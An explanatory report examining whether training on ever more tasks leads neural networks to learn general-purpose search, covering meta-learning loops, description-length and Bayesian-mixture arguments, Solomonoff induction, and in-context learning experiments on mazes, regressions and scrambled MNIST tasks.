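# Would Training on Ever More Tasks Produce a General Learned Search?

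## What do "more training tasks" and "general learned search" mean?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is the branch of machine learning that trains one system on many tasks so that it becomes good at tasks it wasn't trained on. While an ordinary image classifier learns a single task, such as telling cats from dogs, a meta-learning system trains on thousands of small classification problems and, if training goes well, can learn a new one from a handful of examples. Similarly, in planning, a network trained on enough mazes might learn a method for finding paths without retaining anything about any particular maze.

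Such systems often fail on tasks unlike those they were trained on, and researchers disagree about why. The training tasks may have been too few or too similar, and the networks too small. Or the architecture, objective or training method may impose a limit that more tasks won't remove. The disagreement is hard to resolve partly because "more tasks" and "general search" can each mean several things.

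### The two loops of meta-training

An agent might start somewhere in an unfamiliar maze, see only the nearest walls, earn a reward at the exit and have ten attempts. It wanders on the first attempt, but if it learns from its attempts, it walks straight to the exit by the tenth. This improvement within a single maze is the inner loop. A training program then scores the ten attempts, adjusts the network's weights in the direction that would have raised the score, and draws another maze. The repetition across mazes is the outer loop. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the inner loop "adaptation" and the outer loop "meta-training".

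Let $\theta_i$ stand for whatever the system changes while it works on task $i$, and $\omega$ for what only the outer loop changes. Lightly rewritten from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the aim is

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_i \mathcal{L}_i\big(\theta_i^*(\omega)\big), \qquad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\omega}(\theta, D_i),$$

where $D_i$ is the training data of task $i$ and the outer loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ uses separate test data from the same task. The outer loop therefore rewards a way of learning, but only on the tasks it samples. The collection of those tasks, with their frequencies, is the training distribution. If every maze in it has its exit in the north-east corner, "head north-east" scores well and the inner loop has nothing left to learn.

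Four kinds of system fit this scheme, some more neatly than others. In an in-context learner, the inner loop runs entirely in the network's input. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) gave a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) a run of labelled images followed by an unlabelled one. After suitable meta-training, its guesses improved as the run of examples grew, even though its weights stayed fixed. A learned optimizer is a trained network that replaces a hand-written rule, such as Adam, for updating another network's weights, so each of its tasks is a whole training run. A learned reinforcement-learning rule similarly uses the experience of an agent that learns from reward to update the agent's policy.

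Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning in many environments. An environment is software that sets a problem, responds to the model's actions and scores the result. *Agent-World* (2026) used up to 1,978 of them. The inner loop here is whatever the model works out, in its own text and from the environment's responses, while it attempts one problem, so nobody has to design it.

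What counts as one task differs across these systems. Kirsch and colleagues made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by transforming the images with random linear maps and shuffling the labels. An *Agent-World* environment is much larger than one of these tasks. "More training tasks" can therefore mean more draws from one generator or more generators, and there is no reason to expect the two to have the same effect.

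### Search, stored answers and heuristics

Definitions of learned search usually start from an AI safety paper. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. The definition concerns a system's internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no algorithm for doing so; its designer did the optimizing. This report uses "learned search" slightly more loosely, to mean a procedure, acquired through training, that generates or compares candidate solutions and selects one by a criterion.

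This excludes two ways a network could solve a maze. It could replay a stored list of turns, which is useless in any other maze. It could also use a heuristic that works only for mazes, such as dead-end filling, in which it blocks every dead end back to the nearest junction and repeats until one corridor remains. In a maze without loops, that corridor is the solution, and the network finds it without comparing routes.

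Real networks can come close to this. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) studied DT-Net, a recurrent network that other researchers had trained on pictures of small loop-free mazes. They compared it with dead-end filling on about 143,000 mazes and got the same output 98.8% of the time. The matching outputs included wrong answers, because both methods left loops in place when a maze contained them. DT-Net also fails on some mazes that dead-end filling would solve. Still, someone who had seen it run only on loop-free mazes might have concluded that it was searching for paths.

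In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The important property is that a user can retarget it. For example, A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, accepts any start and end point in a graph. A network that finds its way through every maze, but only ever to red objects, can't be retargeted because it doesn't accept new goals. Wentworth does not require the process to solve every problem, which would be computationally infeasible.

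Efficient search needs specialised heuristics, but Wentworth argues that general methods exist for producing them. One method is to drop some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier version, and use its solution to guide work on the full problem. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and the search can use the line's length to choose which branches to try first. For a trip to the grocery store, dropping every constraint except the need for free time reduces the problem to checking the calendar. A general-purpose search may therefore use many domain-specific heuristics, provided it can make new ones when the domain changes, which dead-end filling has no method for doing.

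Hubinger and colleagues' definition concerns what happens inside the system, while Wentworth's concerns its inputs and outputs. In a comment under the post, Oliver Sourbut objected that Wentworth's wording seems to include solving a least-squares problem by matrix inversion, which doesn't weigh any alternatives. The objection matters for the evidence because many experiments on in-context learning use linear regression. A transformer that performs least squares on whatever data it receives has learned something general across linear regressions, but it has not learned to search. *Searching for Search* goes further and expresses doubt that anyone yet knows what "search" is beyond a few clear examples. It seems best to treat searching and being general-purpose as separate properties. Whether a procedure searches depends on its mechanism, so finding out requires looking inside the network. A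 procedure is general-purpose if it still works on families of tasks unlike those in training, once it is given the new problem and goal. Behavioural tests can establish this if the test tasks differ from the training tasks in the right way.

### Three grades of novelty

A task family is a set of tasks that share a form and differ in their parameters, such as all mazes or all linear regressions. A test can differ from training in three ways. It can use a new task from the same distribution, such as another 9×9 maze from the generator that made the training mazes. It can use a task from a new region of the same family, such as a 99×99 maze or a maze with loops. Or it can use a task from a new family.

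Much of meta-learning aims only at new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes the usual result as an algorithm that performs well on new tasks sampled from the training family. The clearest example of testing on a new family is *Meta-World* (2019), in which Yu, Quillen and colleagues built a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Reaching for a puck in two different places changes only a few coordinates, but no continuous parameter describes the difference between reaching for a puck and opening a window. The benchmark's easiest meta-learning test trains on 50 object and goal positions within one task and tests on 50 others. The hardest trains on 45 tasks and tests on distinctly different ones, five of them according to *Meta-World+* (2025), a revision of the benchmark. Yu and colleagues thought it unreasonable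 to expect an agent with only narrow training and no experience of doors to learn quickly to open one.

Success at one grade does not establish success at the next. DT-Net, for example, generalized to much larger mazes but not reliably to mazes with a slightly different structure. It solved every test maze at 9×9, the size it had trained on, and with 3,000 iterations of its recurrent block it also solved all the test mazes up to 99×99, a hundred at each size. Its training mazes had always started at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues let the start square have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes dropped to 72%. Loops reduced accuracy more, and extra iterations did not help.

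Training compares procedures only on the training tasks. Dead-end filling and a true shortest-path search return the same answer on every loop-free maze, so the training score on those mazes gives no reason to prefer the search, even though only the search would still work on mazes with loops.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions $y = w^\top x + \epsilon$ in ten dimensions, where $w$ is a vector of length one. The training vectors all lay within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed direction, which forms a cap on the surface of a sphere, but the test vectors came from the whole sphere. Without noise, models trained with $\phi$ below about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and poorly far outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere, although part of the sphere was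 still missing from training. The best possible Bayesian predictor for the training distribution could not do this with any cap smaller than the whole sphere, because it assigns zero probability to every task outside the cap. The transformers therefore generalized beyond the cap by departing from the optimal predictor for their training tasks. Every test task was still a linear regression, so the result does not show whether transformers can generalize to new families of tasks.

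A model can improve as examples accumulate merely because it is recognising a task from training, which Kirsch and colleagues call task identification. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) makes the same distinction between learning a new task and recovering an old one. The boundary of a task family is not always obvious either. Kirsch and colleagues also trained on digits and tested on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, which could reasonably be called a new family or a new region of "sort small pictures into ten classes". A claim about generalization should therefore specify the training and test tasks.

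### Two readings and a view between them

Let $E$ be the error on held-out families, and suppose the design stays fixed. The design includes the architecture, the objective, the training method and the harness, which is the software that manages a model's context, tools and retries during a test. The scale reading predicts that $E$ keeps falling towards zero as developers add varied tasks, parameters and training. The structural reading predicts that $E$ levels off at a floor above zero, which moves only when developers change the design.

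Either could turn out false. There would be strong evidence against the scale reading if tasks and model size were multiplied several more times and $E$ stayed the same while error on the trained families kept falling, and a change of design then lowered $E$ with no new tasks. A structural claim would be refuted if an unmodified design went below the floor that the claim's proponents had named. They have to name the floor beforehand, because otherwise supporters of scale can always ask for another factor of ten, and supporters of the structural claim can always lower the floor.

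Measured curves seldom show which of the two readings is right. In *Agent-World*, the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, and the gains shrank after 500. That could be a slow climb towards 100% or the approach to a ceiling far below it. *Agent-World* also attributes the early gains to better coverage of important patterns of interaction. In any such test, a growing training distribution may come to include what the test was meant to hold out, and error then falls without any gain in generality. The curve can help decide between the two readings only if the held-out families stay unlike the training ones at every size.

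In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) find that in-context learning on tasks outside training resembles taking a function from the set that pretraining made available and fitting it to the examples by gradient descent. This mechanism suits the structural reading. If it holds, adding examples to the input would never produce a function outside that set. A defender of scale can reply that more pretraining tasks enlarge the set. The dispute is then whether the set ever grows to cover families that were not included in pretraining.

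*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) treats the number of environments as a separate scaling axis. A small Llama model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments generalized better to mathematics benchmarks than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems, which were more numerous but less varied. This result fits the scale reading, but it fits at least as well an intermediate view that the composition of the training distribution matters more than its size.

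Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) state that view outright in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*. They trained agents that work from images on a pool of 200 environments and found that, at a fixed compute budget, adding more types of environment sometimes lowered performance. They then picked 30 environments that together exercised all 72 of the core abilities they had identified, with little duplication and few conflicts between the weight changes needed for different environments. Training on these 30 could beat training on all 200. The fixed budget makes this weaker evidence against scale, since each environment gets less training as the pool grows. The harm from mixing environments also occurred mostly with images. Compared with separate training, mixing lowered performance by 10.7% with images and 1.3% when text replaced them. But *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports a similar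 problem in language-model agents. Reinforcement learning raised success in the training domain but often lowered it in unseen ones, and the size of the drop depended on the training domain.

The regression experiments again separate the number of tasks from their variety most cleanly. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks, drawn from caps ranging from 15° to the whole sphere. With too few tasks, models fitted the training data and failed on everything else. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they succeeded only inside that cap. They succeeded across the sphere only when the tasks were both numerous and widely spread. Added variety can also hurt some kinds of generalization. When Knutson and colleagues retrained maze networks on data that included loops, overall accuracy jumped, but the networks got worse at extending to larger mazes. Because two quite different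 architectures responded in nearly the same way, Knutson and colleagues suggested that generalization depends more on the diversity of the training data than on the choice of model. This fits poorly with a strict structural reading, though the evidence comes from one task and small networks.

The intermediate view predicts that, with the number of tasks and the compute held equal, held-out error depends strongly on the mix of tasks, and that near-duplicates of existing tasks add little. The view would be wrong if the number of tasks alone predicted the error, whatever the mix. The mix is hard to measure, though. For linear functions, the angle between two tasks is a natural measure of how different they are. Agent environments have no such angle, and Zhu and colleagues had to use GPT-5 to break agents' recorded attempts into abilities before they could tell which environments were similar.

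## Why might training on more tasks produce a general method, in theory?

### Storing answers or storing a method

Suppose a network has to solve $K$ mazes. It could store the solution to each one in its weights, at $b$ bits per maze, or it could store a path-finding algorithm, which takes $L$ bits however many mazes there are. The stored solutions take $Kb$ bits in all, so the algorithm is the shorter description once

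$$K > \frac{L}{b}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that storing the solution to one maze takes 200 bits and storing the algorithm takes 100,000. The two then take equal space at 500 mazes. With 100 mazes, the solutions take a fifth of the space the algorithm needs, and with 50,000 they take a hundred times as much. The algorithm's size stays fixed because each new maze arrives in the network's input, so the weights don't need to store anything about it. If training favours short descriptions, adding tasks should at some point make a network switch from memorising to using a method. The regression experiments of Goddard and colleagues fit this pattern, since their models memorised when trained on few tasks and handled new tasks when trained on many.

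But the same calculation shows how a network could fail to learn search. Suppose dead-end filling takes 20,000 bits to describe (also an invented figure). It is a shorter description than the 100,000-bit search for any number of loop-free mazes, because neither length grows with $K$. If every task family needs its own 20,000-bit heuristic, and one search procedure could serve them all, search becomes the shorter description at the sixth family. The number of task families therefore matters more for general-purpose search than the number of tasks.

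OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 prompted an early popular statement of the case for scale, *The scaling hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020). Branwen argued that neural networks generalize better and become "more Bayesian" as their problems get harder, and suggested that this is perhaps because a network behaves like many sub-networks whose average favours simple explanations. In this account, the sub-networks pick up superficial or memorised patterns on small problems, but hard and rich enough problems force them into "true learning".

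Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, may still not find the shorter description. The usual training loss measures prediction error, not the length of the description. A network with room for every answer can therefore reach zero training error by memorising, and the loss then provides no reason to change further. Gradient descent must also be able to reach the algorithm through many small improvements, which is doubtful if half an algorithm is no better than none. A short algorithm may also need more steps of computation than the network has layers.

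There is some evidence that networks favor simplicity anyway. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) cites findings that networks tend to compute simple functions at initialization, before any training, though this doesn't establish what they compute after training. *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets* (Barth and von Petersenn, 2025) starts from the prediction that simpler models generalize better when the data come from a simple source. It turns to pruning techniques, which remove parts of a network, to improve generalization. Pruning would have little to add if ordinary training already found the shortest description. So the description-length argument gives a reason to expect networks to switch from memorizing to using a general method, but it can't predict when, because nobody knows $L$ or $b$ for a real network.

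### What a perfectly trained predictor does

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) works out which predictions achieve the lowest possible loss, without considering how a network stores information. Its training loop draws a task $\nu$ with probability $w_\nu$, lets the task generate a sequence $x$, and has the network predict each symbol from the ones before it. The loss at each step is $-\log \pi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $\pi$ is the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. The network receives no label identifying the task.

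From the network's side, the sequences come from a mixture of all the tasks,

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(x),$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the probability that task $\nu$ generates $x$. The average loss splits into two parts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \xi}\big[-\log \pi(x)\big] = H(\xi) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi \,\|\, \pi).$$

The entropy $H(\xi)$ measures how unpredictable the sequences are, and training can't change it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the network's probabilities are from the mixture's. It is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \xi$, so a network at minimum loss predicts exactly as the mixture does.

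Predicting as the mixture does involves learning from the sequence. By Bayes' rule, the mixture's next prediction is

$$\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu(x_{<t})\, \nu(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad w_\nu(x_{<t}) \propto w_\nu\, \nu(x_{<t}).$$

Each task's prediction gets more weight the better that task has predicted the symbols so far. The weight starts at $w_\nu$, the task's prior weight, which here is its frequency in the training distribution. The network has to learn this updating itself because, with the task's identity hidden, it can't reach the minimum loss any other way.

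Ortega and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 20 memory cells on runs of ten coin flips, each run from a coin with an unknown bias. The ideal predictor needs only the number of heads and tails so far, so it merges histories with the same counts, such as heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads. The trained network's memory states formed a grid that closely resembled the ideal predictor's. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) then compared trained and ideal agents on prediction problems and bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The two behaved alike, and each could approximately simulate the other's internal computation. So the theory describes what networks learn, at least on small problems.

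The mixture also comes with a guarantee. Since $\xi(x)$ is a sum of non-negative terms, it is at least as large as any one of them, so for every task $\mu$ in the training distribution

$$\xi(x) \ge w_\mu\, \mu(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\ln \xi(x) \le -\ln \mu(x) + \ln \frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The left side of the second inequality is the mixture's total loss on the sequence, and $-\ln\mu(x)$ is the loss of a predictor given the task from the start. Not being given the task adds at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ to the total loss, however long the sequence is. With 8,192 equally likely tasks, this bound is $\ln 8192 \approx 9.0$ nats, or 13 bits, which is 0.013 bits per symbol over 1,000 symbols.

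The logarithm favors the scale reading because doubling the number of tasks adds only one bit to the bound on extra prediction loss. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) recounts that Kirsch and colleagues generated up to $2^{24}$ tasks, about 17 million, from handwritten digits. An ideal predictor, one that has reached the minimum loss, would lose at most 24 bits by not knowing which of those tasks it was looking at.

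### A coin that training left out

The guarantee does not hold for a task whose prior weight is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight by the likelihood of the data, so the task's weight stays at zero no matter how much data there is.

Suppose a predictor trains only on coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.4, half of its sequences from each, and then meets a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. Nine heads and one tail in the first ten flips favour the 0.4 coin over the 0.2 coin by

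$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.2}\right)^{9} \times \frac{0.6}{0.8} = 384 \text{ to } 1.$$

The predicted chance of heads has already reached 0.399 and converges to 0.4. More flips only raise the probability that the predictor assigns to the 0.4 coin.

A predictor with a uniform prior over all biases does much better. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it puts the chance of heads at $(h+1)/(n+2)$, which is $91/102 \approx 0.892$ after 90 heads in 100. On that run of flips, it loses about 3.7 bits in total compared with a predictor that knew the bias was 0.9. The predictor trained on two coins loses about 80 bits and goes on losing about 0.8 per flip for ever. (The uniform prior doesn't put positive weight on exactly 0.9 either, but it puts some on every interval around 0.9, and that is enough.)

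Even a very small prior weight lets a hypothesis catch up as evidence accumulates, which is impossible with a weight of zero. If one training sequence in a million had come from a 0.9 coin, that hypothesis would start about 20 bits behind and gain roughly 0.8 bits on the 0.4 coin with each flip, so it would typically catch up in about 25 flips. Adding a billion more sequences from the 0.2 and 0.4 coins instead would not change the limit.

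On the Bayesian account, this ceiling comes from the limited range of the training distribution. Further training on the same coins does not remove it, but adding coins with other biases does, with no change to the architecture or the objective. This fits the intermediate view, on which the mix of tasks matters more than their number, better than it fits the structural reading. No-free-lunch theorems set a related limit. No learner beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible assignment of answers, so a general method has to rely on some structure that its tasks share.

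A real network need not share the ideal predictor's limits. The 0.4 coin gives exactly 90 heads in 100 flips less than once in $10^{24}$ runs, so no realistic training set contains such a run, and the training loss barely constrains what the network does with one. Ortega and colleagues say that accuracy on inputs that never came up in training, especially sequences longer than the training ones, depends on how the network itself generalizes. Trained transformers can beat the Bayesian predictor outside their training region, but the theory doesn't predict when they will.

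### Widening the prior to every program

If the limit lies in the prior, the obvious remedy is a prior that leaves nothing out. Ray Solomonoff described one in 1964. Take a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits as its program. A program $p$ that is $\ell(p)$ bits long comes up with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so each extra bit halves its chance. The probability that the machine's output starts with $x$ is

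$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U(p)=x*$ means that the machine, running $p$, prints something that begins with $x$. Solomonoff induction uses $M$ as its mixture. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones.

Every sequence that a computer can generate now has positive weight, so the problem with the missing coin disappears. If the shortest program for a source is $N$ bits long, the source's weight is about $2^{-N}$, and the bound from the previous argument becomes roughly $N$ bits. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the bound is about 1,000 bits over the whole sequence, even if the sequence never ends. Solomonoff proved a similar bound on the total squared error of the predictions.

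The first argument needed gradient descent to favor short algorithms. Here, the preference comes from the data. Under Solomonoff's prior, short programs generate more of the training sequences, so a network achieves lower loss if it also favors short programs.

No computer can calculate $M$, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can tell which ones will. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore trained networks on a finite version of it. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps, gave it 200 memory cells, and allowed at most 256 output symbols. Their programming language, BrainPhoque, has seven instructions that move along a tape, change the number stored there, jump, or print. Sampling the instructions unevenly raised the yield of interesting programs by a factor of 137, and they prove that such sampling keeps the prior universal as long as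 every program retains some probability.

They trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on the outputs of these programs. Each network trained for 500,000 steps of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in total. The largest transformer had only six layers. To check the method, they also trained networks on random sources with short memories, for which an exact Bayesian predictor exists. The largest transformer matched this ideal predictor, and the largest LSTM (a recurrent network) matched it or came close.

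No such benchmark exists for the random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks with a loose bound computed from the program that generated each sequence. Every network beat the bound, and larger networks generally did better. Sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as expected from the theory.

The tests of transfer are more relevant to general-purpose methods, but their results were weaker. Grau-Moya and colleagues took transformers trained on random programs and tested them on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. They describe the increase in accuracy as small, although their conclusion calls the transfer remarkable. In the experiments with short-memory sources and algorithmic tasks, the transformers failed to generalize when the researchers lengthened the test sequences from 256 to 1,024 symbols. LSTMs generalized better on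 the short-memory sources.

The 64 million sequences are far from covering all programs. If all seven instructions were equally likely, a particular program of ten instructions would turn up about once in 282 million draws, so most such programs would never appear. Coverage of outputs is better than this suggests, because different programs can print the same thing. Uneven sampling changes the odds, but the number of programs still grows exponentially with their length. A chess program has positive weight in the prior but in practice will never come up. Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that their machine doesn't necessarily favour tasks people care about, whereas books and code written by humans do. They also call it unrealistic to assume that a network can represent the ideal predictor and that training will find it.

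### Can a bounded network come close enough?

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports Sterkenburg's 2018 argument that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff induction. A simple construction shows why a computable approximation cannot have at least one of them, universality. For any trained network that predicts zeros and ones, one can write a program that runs the network and always prints the symbol to which the network gives the lower probability. That probability is no more than one half, so the network loses at least one bit per symbol forever, even though a computer can easily generate the sequence.

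The construction defeats every computable predictor, whatever its architecture or objective, so it isn't evidence for the structural reading. The program that defeats a network also contains a copy of that network, so it grows as the network does. The network may well fail on simpler sequences, but this construction doesn't provide them. It rules out only zero error on everything, which is a much stronger goal than useful generality.

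Some writers think that language models already approximate Solomonoff's ideal. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) defines a computable quantity $\overline{M}$ from a model's training and shows that $\overline{M}(x) \le M(x)$. The bound is true but weak, because a quantity that left out nearly all the programs would also satisfy it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the better point, in reply, that a low prediction loss doesn't show that a model weights programs by their length, since the model could reach that loss with statistical patterns alone. Experiments are still needed to find out what large models actually do.

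Follow-up experiments suggest that training on random programs can teach a transformer something general, at least when the model is given the algorithm to run. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a small transformer to execute only random, meaningless programs in MicroPy, a simple language that can express any computation. The model then correctly executed programs that people had written, using scaffolding that lets a long computation fit into a bounded context. These programs included binary multiplication and a solver for SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

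This is generalization to a substantially different distribution of programs, which is more impressive than the transfer Grau-Moya and colleagues found. But Xu and colleagues gave the model the program and asked for its result, whereas Solomonoff induction has to work back from the result to the program. A model that executes a SAT solver is searching, in a sense, but with a procedure that somebody else supplied. The experiment shows that training on random programs can produce a general interpreter, but it is little evidence about whether such training can produce a general way of discovering programs.

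*Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction across different kinds of data. Small transformers learned to compress several kinds at once, but they generally transferred poorly to kinds absent from training. Large foundation models transfer better, but they have usually also seen far more varied data, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or variety explains the difference.

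### The price of a near miss

All the guarantees so far apply to a network at exactly minimum loss. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review this line of work in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* and argue that next-token training on diverse tasks implicitly teaches Bayesian inference over those tasks. Their review left open what happens when training gets close to the minimum without reaching it, which Li and Teng (2026) address in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they say they then checked and revised.

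Let $\eta$ be the amount by which a network's average loss, summed over a whole sequence, exceeds the minimum. Averaged over the training distribution, the network then does worse than the ideal mixture by at most $\eta$. On a single task of prior weight $w$, however, Li and Teng can only bound the total loss, relative to a predictor that knows the task, by

$$\frac{e}{e-1}\left(\log_2 \frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right) \text{ bits}.$$

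They also show that the $\eta/w$ term is unavoidable in the worst case, up to a constant factor. If the network misses the minimum by a hundredth of a bit in the earlier example of 8,192 equally likely tasks, the logarithm is still 13, but $\eta/w$ is about 82. With the same miss, a task with a weight of one in a billion has a logarithm of about 30 and an $\eta/w$ of ten million.

The proof of the lower bound shows how a low average training loss can hide a large loss on one task. Suppose a task always opens with a string that has probability $q$ in training. A network could predict perfectly everywhere else and guess at random for $N$ binary symbols after that opening. This raises the average training loss by at most $qN$ bits, which is tiny if the opening is rare. On the task itself, however, the network incurs the full loss from all $N$ guesses.

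Li and Teng built this network by hand, and they don't show that gradient descent produces anything like it. Real networks share machinery across tasks, which could protect performance on rare ones. Still, the result limits the case for breadth, because the extra loss from adding tasks grows logarithmically for the ideal predictor, but an imperfect predictor's extra loss on a task may grow in proportion to the task's rarity.

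There are two ways to reduce that amount. The first is to lower $\eta$ with bigger networks and longer training, as the scale reading implies. But $\eta$ has to fall to about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ bits to bring the penalty on the one-in-a-billion task down to the size of the logarithmic term. The second is to raise the weight. Li and Teng prove that if a family receives a fraction $\lambda$ of the training, the network's average extra error on it, compared with an ideal predictor for that family alone, is of order $\log(1/\lambda) + \eta/\lambda$, however rare the family was before. At a tenth of the training, this expression is $3.3 + 10\eta$. For any family that developers can name in advance, changing the mix looks much easier than driving down the loss. The theorem gives no guarantee for a family with zero weight. It also doesn't cover longer test sequences, since it assumes that training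 and test sequences have the same length.

### From prediction to search

These results concern prediction, and a good predictor need not compare candidate solutions at all. But prediction can make search faster. A system that can recognise a correct solution could simply try candidates, starting with those it considers most likely. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* gives the time for such a search as

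$$\tau = 2^{\ell(h)}\, T(h),$$

where $h$ is the sequence of steps that leads to the solution, $T(h)$ is how long those steps take, and $\ell(h)$ is the length of $h$ in bits under the system's current encoding. Suppose a solution is 40 bits long and takes a millisecond to run (invented numbers again). The search takes about 35 years. If learning shortens the encoding to 25 bits, the time falls to a little over nine hours.

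Learning shortens the encoding by giving short names to pieces that recur in past solutions, such as a standard routine in a program. The search procedure itself is general from the start and needs no training. Training on more tasks can improve the order in which the search tries candidate solutions, so the gain on a new family of tasks depends on whether its solutions reuse the named pieces. If they reuse none, the search is no faster, and it can become slower because the familiar pieces already have the short names and everything else needs longer ones.

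## What happens to in-context learners as tasks, model size and memory grow?

Researchers can generate thousands of small classification and regression tasks, so they can observe how a network's behavior changes as the number of training tasks grows. The case for scale in this setting goes back to experiments by Kirsch and colleagues in 2022. Earlier researchers had made learned algorithms general by restricting them, for instance by allowing only gradient-based update rules. Kirsch and colleagues tested whether an ordinary transformer would learn a general learning algorithm without such restrictions if it trained on enough tasks.

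### Thousands of tasks from one set of digits

There are far too few labelled image collections to serve as training tasks, so Kirsch and colleagues made their own from MNIST. For task $k$, a random matrix $A^{(k)}$ multiplies every image $x_i$, treated as a list of $N_x$ pixel values, and a random permutation $\rho^{(k)}$ renames the ten labels:

$$D^{(k)} = \{(A^{(k)} x_i,\ \rho^{(k)}(y_i))\}, \qquad A^{(k)}_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1/N_x).$$

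In one task, every image of a three might be labelled 7, and each image would look like noise to a person. The matrix destroys the arrangement of the pixels but roughly preserves which images are close to each other, so the task is still learnable. Because the labels are shuffled, a network can't work out a digit's label in a new task until it has seen some labelled examples.

Each training sequence comes from a single task. The transformer receives an image together with the correct label of the image before it, guesses the new image's label, and moves on. The loss adds up the errors over the whole sequence,

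$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim p(D)} \left[ \sum_{j=1}^{N_D} \ell\big(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1}, x_j),\, y_j\big) \right],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the transformer, $D_{1:j-1}$ contains the examples so far, and $\ell$ is the logarithmic loss of the Bayesian mixture account, applied only to the labels.

For comparison, they trained a plain feed-forward classifier that saw one image at a time and no labelled examples. It could succeed only by storing the tasks in its weights, and the number of tasks it could fit rose in proportion to its size. Small transformers could also fit only a limited number of tasks. With enough parameters and training tasks, though, transformers could fit a seemingly unlimited number, including tasks they hadn't trained on. The description-length argument predicts this kind of switch, which here required at least $2^{13}$ (8,192) tasks.

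Kirsch and colleagues tracked the switch by measuring how much accuracy rose between the first guess in a sequence and the last. With few training tasks, the transformers memorised them and accuracy didn't rise. With more tasks, it rose on the training tasks but not on new ones, which is the sign of task identification. With many tasks, accuracy also rose on new scramblings of the digits and on scrambled images from Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

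They then tested a transformer trained on MNIST tasks on several image sets. The table gives its percentage accuracy on the 100th image after 99 labelled examples. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. All five sets have ten classes, so random guessing scores about 10%.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR10 | SVHN |
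|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, learning in context | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 |
| LSTM, learning in context | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| VSML, in context, with built-in symmetry | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 | 17.5 |
| Gradient descent from scratch | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| MAML (gradient descent from a learned starting point) | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 17.4 | 11.3 |

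The MNIST column tests new tasks from the training distribution. The other columns test tasks further from that distribution, and the transformer beat ordinary gradient descent on all of them. On Fashion MNIST, it did as well as a transformer trained on Fashion MNIST tasks. Transfer from Fashion MNIST to MNIST was weaker but still worked.

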